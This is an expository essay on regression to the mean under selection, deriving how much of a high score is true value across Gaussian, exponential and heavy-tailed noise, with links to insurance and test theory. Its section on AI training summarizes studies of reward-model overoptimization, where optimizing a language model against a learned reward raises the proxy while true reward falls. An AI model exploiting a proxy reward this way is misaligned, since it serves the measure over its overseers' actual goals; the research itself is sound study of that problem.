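# How much true value a high score contains when signal and noise have comparable tails

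## The question and the model behind it

People who choose among many candidates usually cannot see how good each one is. A funder who ranks research proposals has only a reviewer's ratings, and a health ministry that ranks treatments has only trial results. Both measures mix quality with error. The candidates at the top of the ranking tend to be good, but they also tend to be lucky, so their quality usually falls short of their score. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

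How much the very highest scores overstate quality depends on how quickly large qualities and large errors become rare. If large errors become rare much faster than large qualities, a very high score is almost entirely quality. If large qualities become rare much faster, a very high score is almost entirely luck, and the proposals that earn one may be no better than proposals chosen at random. Intuition is a poor guide to the cases in between, where extreme quality and extreme error are about equally rare.

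The standard model is a sum:

U = V + X

For the funder, V is the true value of a proposal, X is the reviewer's error (the noise), and their sum U is the rating (the score). The funder wants V but sees only U. Unless stated otherwise, V and X are independent, so brilliant and dull proposals face the same distribution of errors. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use this sum with normally distributed noise as the simplest case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its worth once people optimize for it. They call this case "regressional" and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, keep the sum but allow other noise distributions. In an example close to the funder's, they draw documents at random from a vast space of possible research proposals and keep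 those that a human rates very highly.

The central quantity is the conditional mean m(t) = E[V | U = t], the expected true value of a proposal whose rating is exactly t. The limit of m(t)/t as t grows is the recovered fraction, the average share of a very high rating that is true value. Full recovery means this fraction is 1. Full reversion means m(t) falls back to the ordinary mean E[V] as t grows, so extreme selection gains nothing. The recovered fraction can be 0 without full reversion. If m(t) grew like the square root of t, for example, the fraction would be 0, but stricter selection would still find better proposals on average.

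### Classes of tail

The tail of a distribution is P(X > t) for large t. A handy way to compare tails is by the probability that an error larger than t is also larger than t + 1.

| Tail | Behaviour of P(X > t) | Chance of passing t + 1, having passed t | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinner than every exponential | falls faster than e^(−λt) for every λ | tends to 0 | normal |
| Exponential | close to c·e^(−λt) | tends to e^(−λ) | exponential |
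| Subexponential | two independent copies sum to more than t about twice as often as one copy exceeds t | tends to 1 | lognormal; tails like e^(−t^a) with 0 < a < 1 |
| Power law (a kind of subexponential tail) | close to c·t^(−α) | tends to 1 | Pareto, Student's t |

A normal error that has passed 4 standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of passing 5. An exponential error with λ = 1 that has passed any level t has a 37% chance of passing t + 1. For a Pareto error with α = 3, that chance rises with t, from 51% at t = 4 to 97% at t = 100.

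A light tail stays below some decaying exponential, as the first two kinds in the table do. A heavy tail eventually exceeds every decaying exponential, so e^(λt)·P(X > t) goes to infinity for every λ > 0. Subexponentiality is slightly stronger than heaviness. The "twice" in its definition comes from the two chances that two independent draws give for a single draw to exceed t alone. If the sum exceeds t no more often than that, a large sum almost always comes from one large term. In a power law, α is the tail index and c is the tail constant, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The density falls like t^(−α−1), and some authors quote that exponent instead. A regularly varying tail is a power law multiplied by a slowly changing factor such as a logarithm.

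### The density of true value at a given score

Suppose V and X have densities f_V and f_X. A proposal with true value v receives the rating t only if its error is t − v. By independence, the joint density of that combination is f_V(v)·f_X(t − v), and dividing by the total density of the score gives

density of V at v, given U = t: f_V(v)·f_X(t − v) / ∫ f_V(w)·f_X(t − w) dw

The denominator does not depend on v, so the density of V given U = t is proportional to f_V(v)·f_X(t − v). The first factor measures how common proposals of value v are, and the second measures how common errors of size t − v are. The conditional mean m(t) is the average of v under this density.

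The shape of the product matters as much as its average. Suppose V and X both have densities proportional to e^(−|x|^p). Swapping V and X changes nothing, so m(t) = t/2 for every p. When p = 2, the normal case, the product peaks at v = t/2 and drops steeply on both sides, so nearly every proposal with a high rating is about half value and half error. When p = 1/2, the product peaks at v = 0 and v = t. At a score of 100, the density at either end is about 63 times the density in the middle, and this ratio grows as the score rises. Some top proposals are then almost all value and the others almost all error. Thomas and Kwa place the change between these two cases at p = 1, where the tail is exponential. A funder who knows only that the recovered fraction is one half cannot tell which case applies.

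### Exact scores and thresholds

Funders rarely look for a rating of exactly t. They accept everything above a cutoff, and the expected true value of what they accept is an average of m over the scores above it:

E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ m(u)·f_U(u) du / P(U ≥ t), with the integral running from t upwards

If m(u) tends to E[V] or grows without limit, so does this average. If m(u)/u tends to a recovered fraction r, then the accepted proposals' mean true value divided by their mean score also tends to r. Dividing by the cutoff t instead can overstate r. For example, when the score has a power-law tail with index 3, the mean score above t is about 1.5t. If the recovered fraction is one half, the accepted proposals have a mean true value of about 0.75t, so a funder who divided by the cutoff would get 75% instead of 50%. For a normal score, the two divisors are nearly equal when the cutoff is high, because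 nearly all scores above it are just above it.

Results for scores above a threshold do not automatically carry over to exact scores, because an average of m can converge while m itself keeps fluctuating. Results about exact scores need regular densities, while threshold results need only the tail of the noise, because the density of V given U ≥ t is proportional to f_V(v)·P(X ≥ t − v).

### Two theorems and the cases they leave open

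Thomas and Kwa proved two theorems about threshold selection in a technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso restated both in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on training language models against learned rewards.

**Full reversion.** If V has a finite mean, X is subexponential, and t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1, then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t → ∞.

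When t is large, the tail of X is so flat that P(X > t − v) hardly changes across the ordinary values of V, so the funder learns almost nothing from a pass about which ordinary value a proposal has. Proposals that pass because V is enormous are too rare compared with those that pass on error alone to shift the average.

The third condition requires the noise to have the heavier tail by more than a linear factor, because even a few proposals with very high true value can raise the average. A proposal that passes because of its true value has a value of about t or more. Such proposals make up roughly P(V > t)/P(X > t) of all that pass, so they add about t times that ratio to the average, and this product must go to zero as t grows. For two power laws, the tail index of V must therefore exceed that of X by more than 1. If the noise has index 2, the gain from selection disappears when V has index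 3.5, but the theorem does not apply when V has index 2.5, even though the noise still has the heavier tail.

If error is independent of true value V, selecting proposals that score at least t does no worse on average than selecting at random. For any fixed error x, a proposal passes when V ≥ t − x, and this condition cannot lower the mean of V. Thomas and Kwa therefore use "catastrophic" to mean no better than random, by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses a skill entirely. They expect real ratings to violate independence.

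If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0 as t increases, and V has a finite mean and no upper bound, then the expected true value E[V | U ≥ t] goes to infinity.

For any level c, a proposal with V below c needs an error at least one unit larger to pass the cutoff than a proposal with V above c + 1 does. When the cutoff is high, the errors needed are far rarer than errors one unit smaller, so nearly every proposal that passes a high enough cutoff has a true value of at least c, whatever c is.

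The argument requires only that V be unbounded, so the theorem is general but doesn't give the rate at which expected true value grows. In the ranking of 2,000 health interventions in Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023), quality and error are normal with equal variances, and expected quality is half the measured performance. If the noise is normal with variance 1 but the density of V falls like e^(−v^4), the product f_V(v)·f_X(t − v) peaks where 4v³ = t − v, so a score of 1,000 corresponds to a true value of about 6. As the score rises, expected true value still grows without limit, but its ratio to the score tends to 0.

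Kwa and colleagues checked both theorems by simulation. They drew N items, kept the one with the highest score, recorded its true value, and repeated this 100 times for each N up to 65,536. In every noise setting except Lévy noise, V had twice the standard deviation of X, so ordinary scores were mostly true value. Lévy noise has a tail so heavy that its variance is infinite, and with it selection achieved little at any N. With normal noise, the winner's true value rose steadily with N. They also paired lognormal noise and two kinds of Student's t noise with two distributions of V. In five of these six pairings, the winner's true value first rose and then began to fall at an N of about 100 to 1,000. The sixth pairing, noise with tail index 5 against true value with tail index 10, peaked only near N = 100,000. So the limit can describe moderate selection poorly, even where the full-reversion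 theorem applies.

Thomas and Kwa can extend the first theorem by swapping V and X. If V is subexponential and its tail is heavier than X's by more than a linear factor, and X has a finite mean, then the expected noise in a high score falls back to its ordinary mean. This is full recovery, because the rest of the score is true value.

Neither theorem covers exponential noise. Its tail is too heavy for the second theorem, because the ratio P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) stays at e^(−λ) instead of approaching 0. Its tail is also too light for the first theorem, because the sum of two independent exponential errors exceeds t with probability (1 + λt)·e^(−λt), which is 1 + λt times the probability for a single error, rather than twice. Exchanging the roles of signal and noise settles the case where V is heavy-tailed, but the case where V is also light-tailed remains open.

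The other gap contains pairs of heavy tails of similar weight, either tails that differ by a constant factor or power laws whose indices are within 1 of each other. Full reversion cannot be the general rule there, because if V and X have the same distribution, m(t) is t/2 by symmetry, however heavy the tails are.

### The same quantity in insurance

Actuaries arrived at m(t) by studying how to divide an insurance pool's total loss among its members. Suppose the members bring losses X₁, …, Xₙ with total S. Denuit and Dhaene (2012), in *Convex order and comonotonic conditional mean risk sharing*, propose that member i pay E[X_i | S], that member's expected loss given the total. The payments add up to S, and every risk-averse member prefers this payment to bearing the original loss alone. In a pool of two with losses V and X, the member with loss V pays m(t) when the total is t. Blier-Wong (2026),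 in *A Laplace-based perspective on conditional mean risk sharing*, writes this payment as the same ratio of integrals that the density formula gives for the funder.

Some actuarial results carry over directly. Denuit and Dhaene show that when losses are independent and have log-concave densities (densities whose logarithm is concave, as for the normal), payments never fall as the total loss rises. For the funder, this means the expected value never falls as the rating rises. This isn't guaranteed when the noise is heavy-tailed, which is why the winner's true value could rise and then fall in the simulations.

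A second tool is size-biasing. For a non-negative V with a finite mean, let V* have the density v·f_V(v)/E[V], which gives more weight to larger values, and let V* be independent of X. Then

m(t) = E[V] · (density of V* + X at t) / (density of V + X at t)

so that a question about a conditional mean becomes a comparison of two densities. The formula also accounts for the linear factor in the full-reversion theorem. Multiplying f_V by v makes its tail heavier by one power of t, and the noise has to outweigh V* as well as V.

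Denuit and Robert (2020), in *Ultimate behavior of conditional mean risk sharing for independent compound Panjer-Katz sums*, ask what happens to these payments when the total loss is very large. They distinguish pools where each member's share settles at a fixed positive proportion of the total (in a pool of two, a recovered fraction strictly between 0 and 1) from pools where one loss dominates and the other shares shrink towards 0. The difference matters to pools that charge each member a fixed percentage of the total. If a member's own loss can never exceed b, that member would still owe more than b under a fixed percentage in a bad enough year, but never owes more than b under the conditional mean.

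## Gaussian pairs: a fixed fraction of the score

Suppose proposals' true values and reviewers' errors both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions. Thomas and Kwa's second theorem then guarantees that stricter selection finds ever better proposals, but doesn't specify how fast they improve. In the Gaussian case, expected true value is a constant fraction of the score, and that fraction depends only on the two variances.

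### Completing the square

Let V and X have mean 0 and variances σ_V² and σ_X². The density of V given U = t is proportional to f_V(v)·f_X(t − v), which for two normal densities is proportional to

exp(−½·[v²/σ_V² + (t − v)²/σ_X²])

Two abbreviations shorten the algebra:

k = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

s² = σ_V²σ_X² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

Inside the square brackets, v² has the coefficient 1/σ_V² + 1/σ_X², which equals 1/s², and v has the coefficient −2t/σ_X², which equals −2kt/s². Completing the square gives

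v²/σ_V² + (t − v)²/σ_X² = (v − kt)²/s² + t²/(σ_V² + σ_X²)

The last term does not contain v, so it only rescales the density. The rest is the exponent of a normal density with mean kt and variance s². Therefore m(t) = kt at every score, not just in the limit, and the recovered fraction is k.

If V and X have means μ_V and μ_X, the same calculation applies to the deviations from those means:

m(t) = μ_V + k·(t − μ_V − μ_X)

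To estimate a proposal's true value, the funder subtracts the average rating from the proposal's rating, multiplies the difference by k, and adds the average true value. A reviewer who is equally generous to every proposal doesn't make this estimate less accurate, provided the funder knows how generous the reviewer is. The variance s² stays the same, and m(t)/t still tends to k.

The variance s² also does not depend on t, so true value is as uncertain at a very high score as at an ordinary one. The share V/t has mean k and standard deviation s/t, which shrinks as t grows. In each proposal with a very high score, then, a fraction close to k of the score is true value and the rest is error.

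If errors have twice the standard deviation of true values, with σ_V = 1 and σ_X = 2, then k = 1/5 and s² = 4/5. A proposal rated 10 has an expected true value of 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.89, so on average 8 of its 10 points are error. About 95% of such proposals have a true value between 0.25 and 3.75, and only 1.3% are worse than the average proposal. For proposals rated 100, the 95% range is 18.2 to 21.8, so error makes up 78% to 82% of the rating in nearly every case.

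If the funder accepts everything rated 10 or more, the mean rating of the accepted proposals is about 10.46. Their mean true value is one fifth of that, about 2.1.

The split follows from how quickly normal densities fall. In the example, a true value of 10 with no error has a joint density proportional to e^(−50). An error of 10 with an average true value has e^(−12.5), and a true value of 2 with an error of 8 has e^(−10), the highest of any combination that sums to 10. The exponent falls at a rate of v/σ_V² as value increases and x/σ_X² as error increases. These rates are equal at the most likely combination, so value and error are in the ratio of their variances. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes the result as a compromise, because an extreme in either component alone is disproportionately improbable.

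### Predicting scores and predicting true values

A Gaussian pair forms an elliptical cloud when plotted with true value on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman draws three lines through such a cloud. The long axis of the ellipse follows the direction of greatest spread, but it isn't the best predictor of either variable. The line U = V predicts the score from the true value, because errors average zero. The line V = kU predicts the true value from the score and passes through the points where horizontal lines are tangent to the ellipse.

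A funder who takes an unbiased reviewer's 10 at face value is using U = V to infer a proposal's true value from its score, which unbiasedness doesn't justify. Many unbiased reviews of one proposal would average to its true value, but the proposals rated 10 need not have an average true value of 10.

The line V = kU also gives a compact description of the pair. Let R = V − kU be the distance of a true value from its prediction. Its covariance with the score is σ_V² − k(σ_V² + σ_X²) = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Therefore

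V = kU + R

where R is normal with variance s² and independent of the score.

The factor k applies to scores in their original units. When the score and the true value are each measured in their own standard deviations, the factor is √k. If signal and noise have equal variances, a score 4 standard deviations above average predicts a true value 2.8 standard deviations above average. Using k instead of √k would give 2. A reader's comment under Neyman's post notes that an earlier popular essay on the subject made this mistake.

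### Reliability and Kelley's formula

Francis Galton found this kind of shrinkage in the 1880s when he compared the heights of parents and their adult children. Tall parents had tall children, but on average the children were only about two thirds as far from the mean. The two heights are close to jointly normal, so they give a straight line through the mean with a slope below 1 in the same way, even though a parent's height is not a noisy measurement of a child's. Galton called the effect regression, which gave the statistical method its name.

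In the 1920s, the psychologist Truman Kelley proposed a formula of this type for educational tests. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, discusses it in detail. In the notation used here, the estimated true score of an examinee with score U is

(1 − k)·(mean score) + k·U

Test theorists call k the reliability of the test. If k = 1, the test is perfectly reliable, and each person's estimated true score is their observed score. If k = 0, the scores are pure error, and everyone's estimate is the group mean.

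The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* derives the same slope and estimates it from parallel forms of a test, since nobody observes the variances of V and X separately. Parallel forms have the same true scores and independent errors of equal variance. Two such forms share only V, so their covariance is σ_V². Each has variance σ_V² + σ_X², so their correlation is k. A funder could estimate k in the same way by having two equally accurate reviewers rate every proposal independently.

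Reliability also equals the square of the correlation between true value and score. True value therefore makes up, on average, 81% of a high score when the correlation is 0.9 and 25% when it is 0.5.

Brennan warns that Kelley's formula rests on an assumption that classical test theory does not make. The theory makes the average score a straight-line function of the true score, with slope 1, but it doesn't specify how the average true score depends on the observed score. That relation is a straight line when true values and errors are both normal. For other pairs with finite variances, Kelley's formula is still the best straight-line predictor, but it can be badly wrong for the highest scores. In the simulations by Kwa and colleagues where heavy-tailed noise made the winner's true value fall, k was 0.8. A reliability estimated from ordinary scores applies to extreme ones only for some tail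 shapes.

Brennan also raises the complication that the estimate depends on the group, so an examinee who belongs to several groups has several estimates. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.9 and an examinee scores 130. In a group with a mean of 100, the estimated true score is 127. In a group with a mean of 110 and the same reliability, it is 128.

Kelley's estimates also vary less than the true values, because their variance is only k·σ_V². This matters when measurements differ in precision. Neyman imagines a ministry that runs 1,000 trials whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 and another 1,000 whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so k is 0.5 for the precise trials and 0.1 for the noisy ones. The noisy trials produce the highest raw scores, but their shrunken estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.32, compared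 with 0.71 for the precise trials. The ten highest estimates therefore almost certainly come from the precise trials.

The precise trials usually keep the lead even if the treatments in the noisy trials are one standard deviation better on average. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best estimate is about 2.3 in the precise group and about 2.0 in the noisy group.

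### When the noise level is unknown

The constant fraction disappears if the ministry does not know which trials were noisy. A result then carries information about the noise as well as the treatment, because large results come disproportionately from noisy trials. Neyman calculates the probability r that a result P came from a precise trial and averages the two estimates:

expected quality = r·(0.5·P) + (1 − r)·(0.1·P)

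At a result of 2.5, r is 39% and the expected quality is 0.64. At 4.5, r is 4% and the expected quality is 0.52, so the higher result suggests a worse treatment. At still higher results, almost every trial is noisy and the expected quality approaches 0.1·P. It returns to its earlier peak only when the result reaches about 6.4.

Neyman then lets the standard deviation of the error vary from trial to trial with a lognormal distribution. Expected quality peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and keeps falling as the result increases further. Each trial's error is still normal, but errors pooled across trials have a subexponential tail, so the full-reversion theorem applies. The fixed fraction therefore requires normal errors with a common variance, unless the funder knows the variance behind each score.

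### The Gaussian model in AI training

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimize the language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the formula with non-zero means as the simplest account of what can go wrong. They modeled the learned reward as the true reward plus independent noise, and proved the formula in an appendix for the case where both are normal. They also covered noise of any shape confined to a narrow band around its mean, for which the formula holds up to a small correction. They interpret the formula as a split of optimization effort between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances.

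Under this model, true reward must keep rising with learned reward. Gao and colleagues tested this by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized against those. The large model's score first rose and then fell. They concluded that either the noise violated their assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law was involved. Their experiment rules out independent Gaussian noise as the whole explanation, but it does not identify which of the two alternatives is correct.

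*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses normal distributions, but in a different role. It models the true rewards of candidate answers as independent normal variables, and the optimizer gets information about them only through pairwise comparisons. Error comes from the comparisons and their limited number, rather than from a term added to each score, so the model has no fraction k. The predicted gain rises very slowly with the number of comparisons and closely fitted the paper's experiments with reward models (R² between 97% and 99%).

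In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) treat an AI benchmark score as true capability plus independent noise and select the best of many candidates. In their model, a fixed fraction k of the gain in score is real, however many candidates they search. They do not state that the variables are normal, but the gain grows at the rate for normal variables. Their formula implies that harder selection still increases true capability. With k = 0.81, a gain of 10 points on the benchmark contains 8.1 points of real improvement, and a gain of 20 points contains 16.2. This contradicts their conclusion that stronger optimization does not help and only better measures do, although a better benchmark would raise k.

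### Why the correlation vanishes while true value rises

A theorem by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, seems at first to conflict with a constant fraction. They take normal true values with variance 1 and independent normal noise with variance ε², and keep only the top fraction α of items by score. Among the items they keep, the correlation between true value and score is approximately

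1 / (ε·√(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π))

which tends to 0 as α does. A score that no longer correlates with true value sounds useless, yet the expected true value of the selected items grows without limit.

The decomposition V = kU + R reconciles the two. R is independent of the score, so selecting on the score leaves its standard deviation at s. The selected scores, however, crowd together just above the cutoff. Write σ_U² for σ_V² + σ_X². Above a high cutoff t, the excess U − t is close to exponential with mean σ_U²/t, and its standard deviation is about the same. The part of V that varies with the score, kU, therefore has a standard deviation of about k·σ_U²/t = σ_V²/t, which shrinks to nothing beside s. The correlation is approximately the ratio of the two:

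σ_V² / (t·s) = (σ_V/σ_X)·(σ_U/t)

This result matches the theorem when σ_V = 1 and σ_X = ε, because the square root in the theorem's formula approximates t/σ_U, the height of the cutoff in standard deviations.

For σ_V = 1 and σ_X = 2, direct calculation gives:

| Cutoff | Fraction of items that pass | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores | Mean true value | Correlation of V and U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
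| none | all | 0 | 2.24 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 5.78 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 4 in a million | 10.46 | 0.44 | 2.09 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 2 in 10¹⁹ | 20.24 | 0.24 | 4.05 | 0.05 |

The correlation measures how well the score ranks the selected items, while their mean true value measures how much better they are than the rest. A proposal rated 10 has a higher true value than a randomly chosen one 93% of the time, but a proposal rated 11 has a higher true value than one rated 10 only 56% of the time. So the funder can trust the shortlist but should put little weight on the order within it.

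El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the decline in correlation as extremely slow, which is right when the noise is small. With ε = 0.1, the correlation is still 0.88 among the top one in a million. With ε = 2, as in the table, most of the correlation is gone within the top 1.3%. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimization is useless for the true goal, and they regard the normal case as a very weak version. But further optimization remains useful in the normal case however low the correlation falls, so a vanishing correlation does not show that further optimization is useless.

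In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call Goodhart's law "benign" when the correlation among selected items tends to 0 but their expected true value still tends to its maximum, which is infinite for a normal V. They prove both limits for normal pairs, including correlated ones. Their result on the mean assumes that true value varies more than the noise, but independent pairs do not need that condition. The table shows an example in which the noise has four times the variance of the true value.

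### Extreme observations and hidden causes

The constant fraction also limits what outliers can reveal about cause and effect. Bodik and Thams (2026), in *Extreme proxies for causal identification*, study whether extreme observations can separate the effect of a treatment from the influence of a hidden common cause. Suppose doctors give larger doses D to sicker patients, and the severity C of the illness also affects the outcome Y directly. Severity is hidden, but a laboratory reading W reflects it. A simplified version of their model is

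D = aC + ε_D

W = bC + ε_W

Y = βD + gC + ε_Y

To estimate the effect β, a researcher could look at patients with an enormous dose and an ordinary laboratory reading, hoping that the ordinary reading rules out extreme severity. If it does, the large dose comes from ε_D, which is unrelated to the illness, and Y/D is close to β.

If C and all the ε terms are independent standard normal variables, this fails. The dose is a sum of two normal parts, aC and ε_D, so the severity part takes a fixed share of every extreme dose. Restricting W to ordinary values cuts the variance of C from 1 to about 1/(1 + b²), which lowers the share without removing it. At a very large dose d, severity is about

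d · a/(1 + a² + b²)

and Y/D tends to β + g·a/(1 + a² + b²). If a, b and g all equal 1, the researcher overestimates β by one third, however extreme the doses. Without the laboratory reading, the error would be one half.

Bodik and Thams attribute the failure to the way normal variables combine. An extreme dose is more likely to come from a moderately severe illness, a moderate laboratory error that hides it and a moderately large ε_D together than from one huge ε_D. If ε_D instead has a power-law tail while severity and the laboratory error remain normal, nearly every extreme dose comes from ε_D alone, and Y/D tends to β.

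## Exponential pairs: a uniform split or a constant offset

A normal density falls by a larger factor with each unit further out, so an extreme score most likely combines a moderate true value with a moderate error. An exponential density falls by the same factor with every unit, so moving one unit of a high score from error to true value changes the probability by the same factor wherever the split starts. If that factor is 1, every division of the score is equally likely. Otherwise, one component makes up nearly all of the score, and the other's contribution levels off as the score rises.

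Neither theorem in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* covers exponential noise, but the integrals are simple enough to work out directly.

### Two exponential variables

Let V and X be non-negative, with densities λ_V·e^(−λ_V·v) and λ_X·e^(−λ_X·x). Their means are 1/λ_V and 1/λ_X, so a smaller rate means a heavier tail. A proposal rated t has a true value between 0 and t, and the product that governs its density is

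f_V(v)·f_X(t − v) = λ_V·λ_X·e^(−λ_X·t)·e^(−(λ_V − λ_X)·v)

Only the last factor depends on v, so the density of V given U = t is proportional to e^(−δv) on the interval from 0 to t, where δ = λ_V − λ_X.

If the rates are equal, δ = 0 and true value is uniform between 0 and t, with mean t/2 and standard deviation t/√12, or about 0.29t. A normal pair with equal variances has the same mean, but at high scores the share of true value is close to one half in almost every proposal. In the exponential pair, the share V/U is uniform between 0 and 1 at every score. Among proposals rated 100, one in ten has a true value below 10 and one in ten above 90. A proposal rated 20 has a higher true value than a proposal rated 10 only three times in four.

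Reviewers can also err downwards, but this changes little. Suppose value and error both have the two-sided density (λ/2)·e^(−λ|x|). For a score t, the product of the two densities is still flat for values between 0 and t, and it falls like e^(−2λd) at distance d outside that interval. When λt = 10, about 9% of proposals with that score have values outside the interval, and this fraction shrinks as the score rises.

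For unequal rates, the mean is a ratio of two integrals:

m(t) = ∫ v·e^(−δv) dv / ∫ e^(−δv) dv, both from 0 to t

The denominator is (1 − e^(−δt))/δ, and integration by parts gives (1 − (1 + δt)·e^(−δt))/δ² for the numerator. Dividing,

m(t) = 1/δ − t/(e^(δt) − 1)

The formula holds for either sign of δ. If the noise has the heavier tail, δ is positive, the last term vanishes as t grows, and m(t) levels off at 1/δ = 1/(λ_V − λ_X). The recovered fraction is therefore 0, but reversion is incomplete because 1/δ is larger than the ordinary mean E[V] = 1/λ_V. If true value has the heavier tail, δ is negative and m(t) approaches t − 1/|δ|. The recovered fraction is 1, and the average error in a very high score approaches the constant 1/|δ|.

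Suppose λ_V = 1 and λ_X = 0.5. At a score of 10, the formula gives an expected true value of 2 − 10/(e⁵ − 1) = 1.93, close to the limit of 2. The average proposal has a true value of 1, so selecting for high scores can at most double the expected value. The benefit is also unreliable, because true value among proposals with very high scores is nearly exponential with mean 2. About 39% of these proposals are worse than the average proposal, compared with 63% of all proposals. If the two rates are swapped, a score of 10 contains on average 8.07 points of true value and 1.93 of error.

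### Near ties

The share m(t)/t depends only on δt. When δt is small, m(t) is approximately t/2 − δt²/12, which is close to an even split. The difference between the rates has a noticeable effect only at scores of around 1/|δ| and above.

If λ_V = 1 and λ_X = 0.95, expected true value eventually levels off at 20. The approach to that limit looks like this:

| Score t | Proposals rated t or more | m(t) | m(t)/t |
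|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5% | 2.4 | 48% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,600 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 20 | 1 in 14 million | 8.4 | 42% |
| 50 | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹ | 15.5 | 31% |
| 100 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 19.3 | 19% |

The recovered fraction is 0, but this limit matters only at scores higher than any funder will ever see. If a funder chose the highest-scoring of a million proposals, nearly half of its score would be true value on average. Swapping the rates changes the recovered fraction to 1 and raises expected true value at a score of 10 from 4.6 to 5.4.

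A funder would also struggle to measure such a small gap. An exponential rate estimated from 400 observations has a standard error of about 5%, as large as the difference between the rates. The funder can treat the rates as equal when choosing among a million proposals. That would be a mistake with rates of 1 and 0.5, because 1.3% of proposals score 10 or more, and expected true value has almost stopped rising at that score.

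### The constant as a tilted mean

The levelling-off does not require true value to be exponential as well. Suppose only the noise is exponential, with rate λ. For v up to t,

f_X(t − v) = λ·e^(−λt)·e^(λv)

and for larger v the density is zero. The density of V given U = t is therefore proportional to f_V(v)·e^(λv), cut off at v = t. Raising the score moves the cutoff and changes nothing else. Once the cutoff has passed nearly all of the weighted density, a higher score carries almost no further information about true value, and

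m(t) → E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)]

provided that the numerator is finite. If it is infinite, m(t) grows without limit.

Exponential tilting multiplies a density by e^(λv) and rescales it to total 1. Rare-event simulators use it to make large sums common. As *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* (2017) explains, they draw each term from a tilted distribution and then correct for the change with a weight. Tilting also describes the terms of a sum when the sum is unusually large. In *Light tails* (2013), Broniatowski and Cao study a growing number of independent light-tailed variables whose average also grows. Given that average, a single variable approximately follows a tilted distribution with the same mean, so the tilt must increase with the average. With exponential noise, the tilt stays at λ however high the score, because each extra unit of error reduces the noise density by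 the same factor.

The tilted mean exceeds E[V] unless V is constant, because e^(λv) gives more weight to larger values. For small λ, the excess is approximately λ·σ_V², where σ_V² is the variance of V. Raising the cutoff never lowers the mean of the weighted density, so m(t) never falls when the noise is exponential. If V has a sufficiently thin tail, the gain from selection therefore persists but stays bounded as t grows.

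If true value is exponential with rate λ_V > λ, tilting turns e^(−λ_V·v) into e^(−(λ_V − λ)·v). This gives an exponential density with mean 1/(λ_V − λ), the same limit as before.

If true value is normal with mean 0, tilting adds λv to the exponent −v²/(2σ_V²). Completing the square gives a normal density with the same variance and mean λσ_V². If σ_V = 1 and λ = 1, expected true value is 0.94 at a score of 3, and no score raises it above 1. About 8% of proposals score 3 or more, so a funder who accepts the top 8% already gets nearly all the benefit of selection. Even at the highest scores, 16% of proposals have below-average true value.

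This example also shows how far off Kelley's formula can be. Value and error both have variance 1, so the reliability is 0.5, and the average score is 1 because the error averages 1. For a score of 10, Kelley's formula gives 0.5·(10 − 1) = 4.5, but the expected true value is 1.

With true value uniform between 0 and 1, the two expectations are

E[V·e^(λV)] = (λe^λ − e^λ + 1)/λ²

E[e^(λV)] = (e^λ − 1)/λ

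and their ratio is

(1/λ)·(λe^λ − e^λ + 1)/(e^λ − 1)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this as their first theorem. Because no true value exceeds 1, the cutoff at t has no effect once t ≥ 1, and the formula is exact for every score of 1 or more. For λ = 10, it gives an average true value of 0.90. One proposal in ten scores 1 or more, so the top tenth has the same average true value as the top millionth.

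The theorem also shows that true value and score are uncorrelated among proposals selected at any cutoff of 1 or more. A proposal with true value v passes the cutoff t if its error exceeds t − v. An exponential error that exceeds a given level does so by 1/λ on average, whatever the level, so every selected proposal has an expected score of t + 1/λ regardless of its true value. Further optimization is therefore useless but harmless, so the label "weak Goodhart", which El-Mhamdi and Hoang also apply to normal pairs, is accurate here.

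The published conversion from the rate λ to the noise-to-signal ratio ε contains an error. A uniform variable on this interval has variance 1/12, so λ should be √12/ε, not 1/(ε·√12). For small ε, expected true value is therefore about 1 − ε/√12, not 1 − ε·√12. At ε = 0.1 this gives 0.97 instead of 0.65, so selection works considerably better than the published approximation suggests. The formula in terms of λ is correct.

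### Tails that are only approximately exponential

Reviewers' errors will rarely be exactly exponential. Chen, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher-order conditional tail moments for convolution-equivalently distributed losses*, work with a standard wider class, the exponential-type tails, for which

P(X > t − v)/P(X > t) → e^(λv)

for every fixed v. Membership depends only on the far tail, so errors may have any distribution at ordinary sizes.

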